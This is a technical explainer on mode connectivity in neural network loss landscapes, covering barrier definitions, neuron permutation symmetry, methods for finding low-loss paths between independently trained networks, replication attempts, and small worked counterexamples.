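# Are neural network solutions found from different random starts connected by low-loss paths?

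## Loss, barriers and what it means for two solutions to be connected

Mode connectivity means that a continuous path joins the weights of two trained neural networks, and every network along it fits the data about as well as the two at the ends. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. Training the same network twice from different random weights produces two solutions that are far apart but fit the data about equally well. In 2018, two research groups found curved paths joining such pairs of image classifiers. Researchers had commonly expected these solutions to be separated by regions where networks fit the data worse. They have since proposed several explanations and asked whether the path can be straight once the neurons of one network are reordered to match those of the other.

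### Networks, loss and training

The simplest network in this literature has one hidden layer. It takes an input $x$, for instance the pixel values of an image, and computes

$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a hidden neuron. It forms a weighted sum of the input using its incoming weights $w_i$, applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight $a_i$. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A deep network stacks several such layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its input. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it. All the weights together form one vector $\theta$, so a network with 266,000 weights is a point in a space of 266,000 dimensions.

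The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network fits. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write it in the standard form, an average over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer for example $i$, and $\ell$ penalises the gap between that answer and the network's output, often by squaring it. A weight vector is a global minimum if no other weight vector has a lower $L$, and a local minimum if none in some neighbourhood around it does. Some theorems use the expected loss over the distribution that the examples come from, and some experiments use the share of examples a network gets wrong instead of the loss, so barriers in different papers are not always on the same scale.

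Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it takes one training example, or a small batch, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss on that example rises fastest) and moves the weights a short distance the other way:

$$\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-s_k\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(y_k,f(x_k;\theta^k)\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the step size. The starting point $\theta^0$ is random. In the set-up of Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, for example, each neuron draws its starting weights independently from the same distribution. There is a second source of chance, which Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, call SGD noise: the random order in which the examples arrive, and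 any random alterations that the training program makes to them. Two runs from independent starts normally differ in both respects. A solution, or mode, is a weight vector with low training loss that gradient-based training has reached. It need not be an exact minimum, since training stops after finitely many steps.

### Paths and loss barriers

A path between two solutions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ is a continuous curve $\gamma(t)$ in weight space with $\gamma(0) = \theta_A$ and $\gamma(1) = \theta_B$. It is low-loss if the loss along it stays close to the loss at its ends. The loss barrier of a path is the largest rise in loss above a baseline based on the losses at the two ends, and papers define this baseline differently.

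Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, take the higher end as the baseline, as do Shevchenko and Mondelli:

$$B_{\text{high}}(\gamma)=\max_{t}L(\gamma(t))-\max\{L(\theta_A),L(\theta_B)\}.$$

They call two solutions $\varepsilon$-connected when some path between them has a barrier of at most $\varepsilon$. For straight lines, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtract the loss interpolated between the ends:

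$$B_{\text{int}}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{t}\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B\big)-(1-t)L(\theta_A)-tL(\theta_B)\Big].$$

Frankle and colleagues had earlier subtracted the plain average of the two ends from the highest value on the line.

If both ends have the same loss, the three formulas agree. Suppose instead that the ends have losses 0 and 0.4, and that the loss rises evenly from one to the other. The barrier is then 0 above both the higher end and the interpolated loss, but 0.2 above the average. Entezari and colleagues chose their formula so that a steady slope would not count as a barrier. If the loss instead rises to 0.4 by the halfway point and stays there, the barrier is still 0 above the higher end but 0.2 above the interpolated loss. The interpolated loss never exceeds the loss at the higher end, so a straight line with no barrier by the interpolated formula has none above the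 higher end either. The second example shows that the reverse can fail.

Both straight-line formulas remain in use. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) uses the interpolated version. *BUMP* (2026) and Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), use the average version, but only for pairs whose losses are nearly equal, so the choice makes little difference. Nobody measures an exact zero in practice, and Frankle and colleagues treated a rise in error of less than 2% as no barrier. They evaluated 30 evenly spaced points on the line. Entezari and colleagues evaluated only the midpoint, after finding that its value differed from the maximum along the line by less than $10^{-4}$.

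Any two solutions are joined by infinitely many paths, each with its own barrier. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, therefore defines the barrier between two solutions as the lowest barrier over all continuous paths, measured from the higher of the two endpoint losses. One low-loss path is enough to show that the two solutions are mode connected. A high barrier on the straight line rules out only linear mode connectivity, the special case in which the straight line is a low-loss path.

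### Reordering the neurons

Each neuron sums its weighted inputs from the previous layer, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore changes the weight vector but not the function. Ainsworth and colleagues, in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), credit Hecht-Nielsen with noting this permutation symmetry in 1990. A layer of $m$ distinct neurons can be ordered in $m!$ ways, so any solution has $m!$ equivalent copies, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

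Crisostomi writes out the argument for deep networks. Let a permutation matrix $P$ reorder the rows of one layer's weight matrix. The activation acts on each neuron separately, so the layer's outputs are the same numbers in a new order. Multiplying the next layer's weight matrix by $P^\top$ on the right cancels the reordering, because $P^\top P=I$. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the numbers of possible orders multiply. Hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons give $300!\times100!$ copies, roughly $10^{772}$.

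A network with two neurons shows how this affects the straight line between two solutions. Since $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the network computes $x$ if one neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the other has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Written as (in, out, in, out), its weight vector is $(1,1,-1,-1)$. Swapping the neurons gives $(-1,-1,1,1)$, which also computes $x$. The midpoint between the two vectors is $(0,0,0,0)$, and a network with these weights outputs 0 for every input.

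With squared loss, $x$ as the correct answer, and inputs scaled so that $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$, the loss can be computed at every point on the line. A fraction $t$ of the way along, the network computes $(1-2t)^2x$, so the loss is $16t^2(1-t)^2$. This is 0 at both ends, 0.56 a quarter of the way across, and 1 at the midpoint, where the network outputs 0 for every input. All three formulas give a barrier of 1, even though the two networks at the ends compute the same function.

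Undoing the swap makes the two vectors identical and removes the barrier. Neuron matching generalizes this step by reordering one network's neurons to resemble the other's as closely as possible before drawing the line. Wide layers have too many possible orders to try them all, so matching algorithms may miss the best one. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) therefore treats the barrier measured after matching as an upper bound on the barrier under the best order. A low value shows that a suitable order exists, but a high value may mean only that the algorithm failed to find one.

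In ReLU networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. Entezari and colleagues set this symmetry aside because, they argue, SGD tends to find solutions with balanced weights. It doesn't tend towards any particular order of the neurons, and all orders are equally likely from a random start.

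### Three claims of different strength

Much confusion in this area comes from running together statements about all weight vectors and statements about the ones that training finds. The sublevel set at level $\lambda$ is the set of all weight vectors with loss at most $\lambda$:

$$\Omega(\lambda)=\{\theta: L(\theta)\le\lambda\}.$$

It is connected, in the sense that matters here, if a path inside the set joins any two of its points. With that definition the claims are:

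- **All sublevel sets are connected.** This covers every weight vector, including those that no training run would ever reach.
- **Typical solutions are connected.** With high probability, a low-loss path of some shape joins two solutions that SGD finds from independent starts.
- **Typical solutions are connected by a straight line after neuron matching.** Entezari and colleagues conjectured this for most SGD solutions of sufficiently wide networks.

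If sublevel sets are connected, so are the solutions. When $\lambda$ is the higher of the two losses, both solutions lie in $\Omega(\lambda)$, and a path inside it has no barrier above the higher end. The converse is false, because typical solutions can be connected when others are not. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the experiments of 2018 tested only typical solutions, and they construct an overparameterised network in which no low-loss path joins some of the optima. Connected sublevel sets also don't guarantee a straight low-loss path, since the path inside the set may have to bend. Baturin, whose theorem concerns sublevel sets, states that it does not identify a matching or establish linear connectivity.

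The straight-line claim does not quite imply the claim about typical solutions, although it looks like the strongest of the claims. After matching, the straight line runs from $\theta_A$ to a reordered copy of $\theta_B$, and reaching $\theta_B$ itself requires a further path from that copy. In the two-neuron network, no such path has low loss. Suppose the inputs are symmetric about zero. On any path from $(1,1,-1,-1)$ to $(-1,-1,1,1)$, the first neuron's incoming weight must pass through 0 on its way from 1 to −1. At that point the first neuron contributes nothing, the second outputs zero on either all positive or all negative inputs, and the loss is at least ½. A path that first shrinks one outgoing weight to zero can keep the maximum loss at exactly ½, so curving the path halves the straight line's barrier but cannot remove it, whereas matching removes it entirely.

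*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a similar result for linear networks, which have no activation function, when their weight matrices are invertible. Their minima fall into separate pieces according to the signs of the matrices' determinants. Exchanging two neurons flips a sign, so a path joins any two minima after a suitable reordering of neurons, but some pairs have no path without reordering. In networks where low-loss paths join the reordered copies of a solution to one another, solutions that are connected after reordering are also connected without it.

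The straight-line claim also has a weak and a strong form, which *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes. Weak linear connectivity means that any two networks can be joined by a low-loss straight line after a reordering chosen for that pair. Strong linear connectivity requires a single reordering of each network that allows such lines between all of them. According to the paper, earlier evidence supported only the weak form.

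These claims often appear alongside the claim that a landscape has no spurious valleys. A sublevel set has a spurious valley if it has a separate piece that contains no global minimum. If every sublevel set is connected, there are no spurious valleys, but a landscape without spurious valleys can still have disconnected minima. Sun and colleagues give the toy loss $(vw-1)^2$, the loss of a linear network with one neuron, in which every local minimum is global. The minima form the two branches of the curve $vw=1$, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between the branches crosses $v=0$ or $w=0$, where the loss is 1.

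### What "overparameterised" means

Most theorems about connectivity assume an overparameterised network, one with more neurons or weights than it needs to fit the data. The measure of overparameterisation differs between theorems, and a theorem stated for one measure does not necessarily hold for another.

Some authors compare a network's size with the number of training examples, and the result depends on whether they count weights or neurons. LeNet, a small network in the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, has 266,000 weights for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That is more than four weights per image, yet its hidden layers have only 300 and 100 neurons. The survey by Sun and colleagues includes a theorem that rules out spurious valleys, but it requires at least as many neurons in the last hidden layer as there are training examples. For the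 theorem to apply to LeNet, that layer would have to grow from 100 neurons to 60,000. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterised.

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) measure overparameterisation by how many neurons a network has beyond a minimal one, meaning a network that cannot reach zero loss if any neuron is removed. Two ReLU neurons are minimal for computing $x$ on the whole real line, so a network with three is overparameterised, however many examples there are. For smooth activations and a minimal network whose zero-loss solution is unique up to the order of its neurons, they prove that the reordered copies of that solution are isolated points and that adding one neuron to each layer connects them all.

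Other theorems bound how fast the barrier shrinks as the width tends to infinity. These results depend on how the network is scaled. In the mean-field regime, where Shevchenko and Mondelli's results apply, the output is an average over neurons, the weights move substantially during training, and the neurons behave almost like independent samples. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values.

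### Why isolated minima seemed likely

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so it need not be shaped like a single bowl and can have many separate low points. Sun and colleagues trace the worry about this back to Minsky and Papert, who complained in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* that researchers spoke as though getting stuck at a local optimum were rarely a serious problem. Permutation symmetry made separate low points seem inevitable, since each solution comes with $m!$ copies. In minimal networks of the kind Şimşek and colleagues describe, the copies are indeed isolated.

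Experimenters measured a large loss on the line segment between two SGD solutions, which seemed to confirm that the solutions were isolated. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the resulting picture of optima at the bottoms of valleys with high walls on all sides, and Wilson recalls the belief that retraining from a new start would end in another isolated optimum. However, the experimenters had checked for walls only along the straight line between solutions.

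## Finding a low-loss path between two trained networks

To look for a better path than the straight line, researchers need a family of curves with both ends fixed and a way to choose among them. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts, froze both, and then used gradient descent to train the curve between them.

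### Training the curve

Their simplest curve is a chain of two straight segments that meet at a bend $c$, a weight vector of the same size as the two ends:

$$\gamma_c(t)=\begin{cases}(1-2t)\,\theta_A+2t\,c, & 0\le t\le \tfrac12\\ (2-2t)\,c+(2t-1)\,\theta_B, & \tfrac12\le t\le 1.\end{cases}$$

A quadratic Bezier curve is the smooth alternative. Here $c$ is a control point, which pulls the curve towards itself but usually does not lie on it:

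$$\gamma_c(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,c+t^2\theta_B.$$

In both families $c$ is the only unknown, so finding a curve means optimising as many numbers as the network has weights. Garipov and colleagues minimise the average loss along the curve:

$$\ell(c)=\int_0^1 L(\gamma_c(t))\,dt=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\big[L(\gamma_c(t))\big].$$

Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Draw a random $t$ between 0 and 1.
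2. Compute the weights $\gamma_c(t)$ and run a batch of training examples through the network that has those weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point, as in ordinary training.
4. Move $c$ against the gradient, scaled by how strongly $c$ affects the point.

For the Bezier curve the update is

$$c\leftarrow c-s\cdot 2t(1-t)\,\nabla L(\gamma_c(t)),$$

where $s$ is the step size. The factor $2t(1-t)$ is 0 at the ends and ½ in the middle, so gradients from the middle of the curve move $c$ the most. Averaged over random $t$, these updates follow the gradient of $\ell$. The search is therefore ordinary SGD with $c$ in place of the network's weights, and a pass through the training data usually took less than 50% longer than in normal training.

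A loss with two weights illustrates the search. Let $L(\theta)=(\|\theta\|^2-1)^2$, whose minima form the unit circle, and take $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ as the endpoints. The straight line between them passes through the origin, where the loss is 1. Minimising the average loss along a quadratic Bezier curve puts its control point near $(0,\,2.12)$, and the highest loss on the curve is about 0.05. Some barrier remains because a quadratic curve can't follow a circle exactly. More control points would bring the curve closer to the circle.

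### Relaxing a chain of points

Draxler and colleagues independently found low-loss paths the same year, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). They adapted the nudged elastic band method, which chemists use to find the easiest route from one stable arrangement of atoms to another. The path is a chain of weight vectors joined by straight segments, initially all on the straight line between the two solutions.

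Every point except the two ends then moves downhill, following only the part of the gradient at right angles to the chain. The method also keeps the points spread out. Under plain gradient descent, they would slide along the chain towards the ends, leaving none on the barrier. The automated version, AutoNEB, adds points where a segment still crosses high loss and then repeats the process.

Freeman and Bruna had searched for such paths before either group, using dynamic programming in 2017 to build chains between small networks. According to Garipov and colleagues, that approach struggled to hold even 80% test accuracy with AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

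### The results of 2018

Each row of the table below covers one pair of networks. Garipov and colleagues measured the loss, which includes a small penalty on large weights, at 121 evenly spaced values of $t$ on each path. VGG-16 is a 16-layer convolutional network, and ResNets are deeper networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten.

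| Network and dataset | Higher end | Highest on straight line | Highest on Bezier curve | Highest on one-bend chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Six-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 2.416 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
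| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

A network that gave every class the same probability would have a loss of 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 4.61 on CIFAR-100. The worst networks on the straight lines between CIFAR networks are therefore about as bad as guessing, or worse. The largest barrier, measured from the endpoint with the higher loss, is 0.018 on the Bezier curves and 0.059 on the one-bend chains.

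The pattern also held for a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) reached 596 on the straight line but never exceeded 39 on the Bezier curve, including at its ends.

Test error mostly followed the training loss. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90% on the straight line but stayed at or below 7.0% on the Bezier curve, no higher than at the worse endpoint. The chain for Wide ResNet was an exception, because its test error rose from 4.6% at the worse endpoint to 10.4% even though its training loss hardly rose.

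More than one low-loss curve can connect the same two networks. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains, each with one bend, between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which lay 50 apart in weight space. Both bends started at the midpoint between the networks but ended up 29.6 apart. In a separate test on four sizes of the six-layer network, larger networks had a smaller gap between the worst loss on the curve and the loss at its ends.

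Draxler and colleagues worked with simple convolutional networks, ResNets and DenseNets (networks in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found a barrier near the middle of the straight line. According to Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Draxler and colleagues reported a highest training loss of 0.0324 along the low-loss path for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

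These pairs differed only in their random start and SGD noise. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare and colleagues (2018) applied the curve search to pairs of networks trained with different batch sizes, optimisers, data augmentation, weight decay and learning-rate schedules. Garipov and colleagues report that the search connected those pairs too.

### Attempts to repeat them

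Tian and colleagues had much less success with both methods. They ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10, using the original code and its standard configuration. The highest training losses along the four paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65. A well-trained network in this setting has a loss of around 0.01, and an untrained one around 2.3. In four runs with a faster configuration, the highest losses ranged from 1.24 to 4.20. Draxler and colleagues had warned that AutoNEB does not find a path in every run.

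The criticism of Garipov and colleagues is more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker. Their released training script uses the same random seed unless the user changes it, so two runs start from identical weights. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and compared them layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, but with a new seed they were all below 0.08. Tian and colleagues conclude that the paths published in 2018 joined solutions that were already close together.

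The script does not support that conclusion, because it uses PyTorch, whereas Garipov and colleagues ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow. They also state that the two networks in each pair had different random initialisations. The failed rerun is stronger evidence. When Tian and colleagues connected two independent VGG-16 networks, the training loss along the curve rose above 1.15, compared with a reported maximum of 0.045 in the 2018 paper. A single rerun cannot show whether the pair of networks, the settings or the code caused the difference.

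### Moving one layer at a time

Tian and colleagues propose an algorithm that walks from one solution to the other instead of bending a curve between them. At each iteration it does the following:

1. Move some of the layers a small way towards their values in $\theta_B$. For ResNet-18 the step was about a thousandth of the remaining distance or less.
2. Rescale the weights in each layer to restore their original variance.
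3. Train the network briefly. For ResNet-18 this meant until the loss fell below 0.04, or for about 200 steps at most.
4. Rescale again and record the result as the next point on the path.

Moving halfway towards an unrelated network shrinks the weights, because the average of two independent weights with mean 0 and variance $v$ has variance $v/2$. This shrinkage makes further training harder, and the rescaling compensates for it.

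The choice of layers matters most. The algorithm starts with the layers nearest the input and adds the others in the order data flows through the network. When Tian and colleagues moved every layer of ResNet-18 at once, the walk stopped at the barrier. Without the brief training, the loss exceeded 4, and without the rescaling, it rose to about 0.2.

They tried at least ten pairs of independently trained networks for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, a convolutional network called DLA, and a small transformer called CCT. Training loss stayed below 0.1 on all these paths, and around 0.04 for ResNet-18. They lowered the peak training loss on one ResNet-18 path to below 0.006 by training the two end networks for longer and doing more tuning. On CIFAR-100, they connected three pairs of ResNet-18 networks and three pairs of DLA networks. They also found paths for VGG, DenseNet,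 MobileNet, EfficientNet, RegNet and ShuffleNet on CIFAR-10.

Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on the same networks. They ran AutoNEB on pairs drawn from nearly 40 CCT networks and picked out three of the networks. AutoNEB connected the first to the second with a peak loss of 0.58 but failed to connect the first to the third. The layer-wise algorithm connected the first to the third with a peak loss of 0.3. That is well above the losses on their other CCT paths, so both pairs count as connected only under a loose threshold.

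The algorithm also connected networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Because the two networks then have weights of different sizes, the algorithm first retrains the one with larger weights while shrinking them, then completes the path with the layer-wise walk. Gotmare and colleagues had tried earlier methods on such pairs in 2018, although Tian and colleagues say that this had not been done.

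Training loss stayed low along the ResNet-18 paths, but test loss rose and came back down only near the far end. The walk is also slow, taking 21 hours for one ResNet-18 path on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor.

### Beyond image classifiers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that classify small images. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) applied the layer-wise algorithm to two other kinds of model, with one pair of each. Tian is an author of both papers, so this extension of the earlier work is not an independent replication.

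The first pair were diffusion models trained on photographs of flowers. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Training loss stayed below 0.04 along the layer-wise path, while AutoNEB's path between the same two models peaked at 0.17. The second pair were NanoCLIP models, which learn to match pictures with their captions. The layer-wise path between them peaked at a loss of 0.09 and kept training accuracy at 95% or more, while AutoNEB's path reached a loss of 6.69 and its accuracy fell to 5%.

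Yao and colleagues had to change two parts of the algorithm. First, they ordered the layers according to each model's structure. In the diffusion model, corresponding layers on the input and output sides move together, while in NanoCLIP the order alternates between the image and text halves. Second, they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, for the brief retraining. With plain SGD, the NanoCLIP loss rose by as much as two orders of magnitude.

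Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 networks along the low-loss path between the two diffusion models and scored them with a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Most networks in the middle of the path scored worse than those at the ends, although their training loss was nearly the same. The loss on test images also rose, to 0.15.

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) returned to the simple Bezier curve. A physics-informed network learns to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting examples. Their one-dimensional test problem was $u''(x)+f(x)=0$ with $u(0)=u(1)=0$. They trained one pair of networks on the squared error in the equation and another on an energy that the solution minimizes.

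Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard search for a path that minimises the squared departure from the loss at the first end, rather than the average loss, so a rise twice as high counts four times as much. For both loss functions, their graphs show a high barrier along the straight line between the networks and a flat loss along the curved path. They conclude that different random starts lead to the same basin, which is a broad claim to base on one pair of networks for each loss function.

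### Solutions from different optimisers

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* whether the optimiser affects which solutions connect. They compared AdamW, a version of Adam that is standard for training language models, with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. AdamW produces weight matrices in which a few directions dominate, while Muon's are more even.

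Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 language models, with about 30 million weights, on five text collections, using five random seeds. They reordered and rotated parts of one network to match another, then trained a path with one bend between them, so the path does not join the two original weight vectors. For networks from the same optimiser, the average barriers along these paths were between 0.01 and 0.06, measured in validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) above the interpolated loss. After matching alone, the straight line had a barrier of 0.18 to 0.45, so both steps contributed.

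They also joined an AdamW solution to a Muon solution in a larger model. The losses at the two ends were 3.51 and 3.48, and the highest of five values between them was 3.55. The barrier was therefore 0.04 measured from the higher end, or 0.06 measured from the loss interpolated between the two ends.

Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that the choice of optimiser can affect whether solutions are connected when a network is too narrow. With weight decay, if AdamW converges, every weight in its solution is below a fixed limit in magnitude. Muon instead limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a network with two hidden neurons, they construct a dataset where the zero-loss solutions within AdamW's limit are disconnected from those within Muon's.

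The proof uses the same obstruction as the two-neuron network that computes $x$. The dataset contains each input $x$ together with $-x$, and the correct output is always 1. On any path between the two pieces, one neuron's weighted sum on some $x$ must pass through zero. At that point, the other neuron can be active on only one of $x$ and $-x$, so the network outputs 0 instead of 1 on at least one of them. With half the squared error as the loss, every path has a barrier of at least ½, and reordering the neurons doesn't remove it. By contrast, they prove that for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, all zero-loss solutions within one optimiser's limit form a connected set.

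### What a path search can establish

A successful search proves that a low-loss path exists between one pair of networks, provided that the loss is low everywhere on the path, but such a path may still exist when a search fails. AutoNEB failed on a pair of CCT networks that the layer-wise algorithm later connected. The Bezier search can fail even in the two-weight example with the circle of minima. If the control point starts at the exact midpoint of the straight line, every gradient points along the line and the curve never leaves it, even though a semicircle with zero loss joins the two ends. Showing that two solutions are disconnected requires an argument that covers every path, like the proofs for networks with two neurons.

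The measurements could also miss rises in loss between test points. In Garipov and colleagues' VGG-16 experiment on CIFAR-10, the ends were 50 apart and the chain was 1.83 times as long as the straight line, so the 121 test points were about 0.76 apart on average. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, it can rise between neighbouring points by at most $K$ times half their spacing. On the straight line, the loss climbed by 2.5 within 25 units of one end, so $K$ was at least 0.1 on that stretch. A slope of 0.1 on the chain could allow an undetected rise of about 0.04, which is as large as the loss at the ends, and a steeper slope could allow a larger rise.

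The training objective also allows narrow peaks, because a peak of height 1 that covers a thousandth of the values of $t$ adds at most 0.001 to the average loss.

Garipov and colleagues describe a path between two networks on which testing a grid of points would almost certainly miss the peak in error. In an $n$-layer ReLU network without batch normalisation (layers that standardise the outputs of neurons), the weights of every layer can be multiplied by $t$ and the biases (constants added to each neuron's weighted sum) of layer $i$ by $t^i$. This rescaling multiplies the outputs by $t^n$ without changing which class has the highest output. The path shrinks the first network to zero in this way and then grows the second from zero. Accuracy drops only at the point where all the weights are zero, so a grid that skipped this point would show no rise in error. The loss would reveal the problem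 because it climbs as the outputs shrink.

Later studies checked the gaps between steps more closely. Tian and colleagues tested 50 points between each pair of neighbouring steps on a CCT path and found low loss throughout. Yao and colleagues tested 20 on the NanoCLIP path, where the highest loss increased by less than 5.3%. The layer-wise walk stops near $\theta_B$ rather than exactly at it, so one more segment is needed to complete the path. For the diffusion model, Yao and colleagues measured a maximum loss of 0.038 on a straight segment to $\theta_B$, slightly above the 0.034 on the rest of the path. These checks don't prove that the loss stays low everywhere, but a tall peak could now go undetected only if it were narrow enough to fit between the more closely spaced test points.

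Tian and colleagues hypothesize that a low-loss path may always exist between SGD solutions, whatever their random seeds or training settings. All SGD solutions would then lie in one connected low-loss set. Taken literally, this is false for very small networks. In the two-neuron network that computes $x$, training is equally likely to reach either order of the neurons, and no low-loss path joins the two. The hypothesis is plausible only for larger networks, such as the ones they tested. It must also specify a loss level, since two solutions may be joined by a path with loss below 0.3 but not by one with loss below 0.04.

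With those limits, ten successes in ten attempts are reasonable evidence that one connected set contains at least 85% of the solutions from a training recipe. If one set contained 85% of the solutions and another contained 15%, two random solutions would fall in the same set 74.5% of the time, and ten independent pairs would all do so about 5% of the time.

Permutation symmetry strengthens this result. Training favours no order of the neurons, so applying the same reordering to every network in a connected set gives another connected set with the same share of the solutions. If that share is more than half, the two sets must overlap, so they form a single connected set. The majority set therefore contains every reordered copy of each of its members. If the ten successes are representative, low-loss paths connect the $m!$ copies of a typical solution in these networks.

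The evidence that solutions are always connected is much weaker. Ten pairs cannot rule out a minority of solutions that are not connected to the rest, and the paths between networks with different training settings cover only a few combinations. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory supports the full hypothesis. Shevchenko and Mondelli prove that typical SGD solutions are connected in the mean-field regime, by building a path without optimising a curve, but their proof does not cover networks such as ResNet-18 or CCT. Reducing the maximum plausible size of this minority from 15% to 1% with the same confidence would require about 150 pairs without a failure. At 21 hours for each ResNet-18 path, this would take roughly 3,150 hours on an H100.

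## How much width connects all minima, and counterexamples

A proof can settle the question for every pair of solutions at once. The easiest case is a network without an activation function.

### A network that can be solved by hand

A linear network with one input, one output and $h$ hidden neurons, with incoming weights $u=(u_1,\dots,u_h)$ and outgoing weights $v=(v_1,\dots,v_h)$, computes $(u\cdot v)x$. It fits $y=x$ exactly when $u\cdot v=1$. With one hidden neuron, the loss is again the toy loss $(vw-1)^2$, whose minima form a hyperbola with two separate branches.

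Adding a neuron connects the two branches. Let $u=v=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. Then $u\cdot v=1$ for every $\theta$, so the loss stays at zero as $\theta$ rises from 0 to $\pi$ and both vectors turn from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$. The added neuron's weights are zero at both ends, so the endpoints are one-neuron networks from opposite branches. Halfway along the path, the original neuron's weights pass through zero and the added neuron produces all of the output.

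All the minima are now connected, not just these two. For a given nonzero $u$, the vectors $v$ with $u\cdot v=1$ form a straight line, so $v$ can slide along it to $u/\|u\|^2$. Then $u$ can move to any other nonzero vector while $v$ stays equal to $u/\|u\|^2$, as long as $u$ avoids the origin. In a plane $u$ can go around the origin, whereas with one neuron it moves on a line and can't change sign without crossing the origin.

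Even within one connected piece, a straight line can be a very bad path. In the one-neuron network, $(k,1/k)$ and $(1/k,k)$ lie on the same branch, and the curve $(s,1/s)$ joins them at zero loss. At the midpoint of the straight line both weights equal $(k+1/k)/2$, so their product is

$$\frac{(k+1/k)^2}{4}.$$

For $k=2$ the product is 1.56 and the loss is 0.32. For $k=10$ the product is 25.5 and the loss is about 600. The barrier grows without bound as $k$ increases.

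Both effects come from continuous symmetries, which are smoothly varying changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* uses these symmetries to count the connected pieces of the minima. In two consecutive linear layers, multiplying the earlier weight matrix by an invertible matrix $g$ and the later one by $g^{-1}$ doesn't change the function. The rotation above is one such symmetry. With one neuron between the layers, $g$ is a nonzero number, so its possible values form two connected pieces, the positive and the negative numbers. With $h$ neurons, $g$ is an invertible $h\times h$ matrix, and these matrices also form two connected pieces, according to the sign of the determinant.

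A linear network with $l$ square weight matrices has $l-1$ places to insert such a $g$. If the input and target matrices are invertible too, its minima form exactly $2^{l-1}$ pieces. The number doesn't depend on $h$ because the input and output in this set-up widen along with the hidden layers, so there is never a spare neuron.

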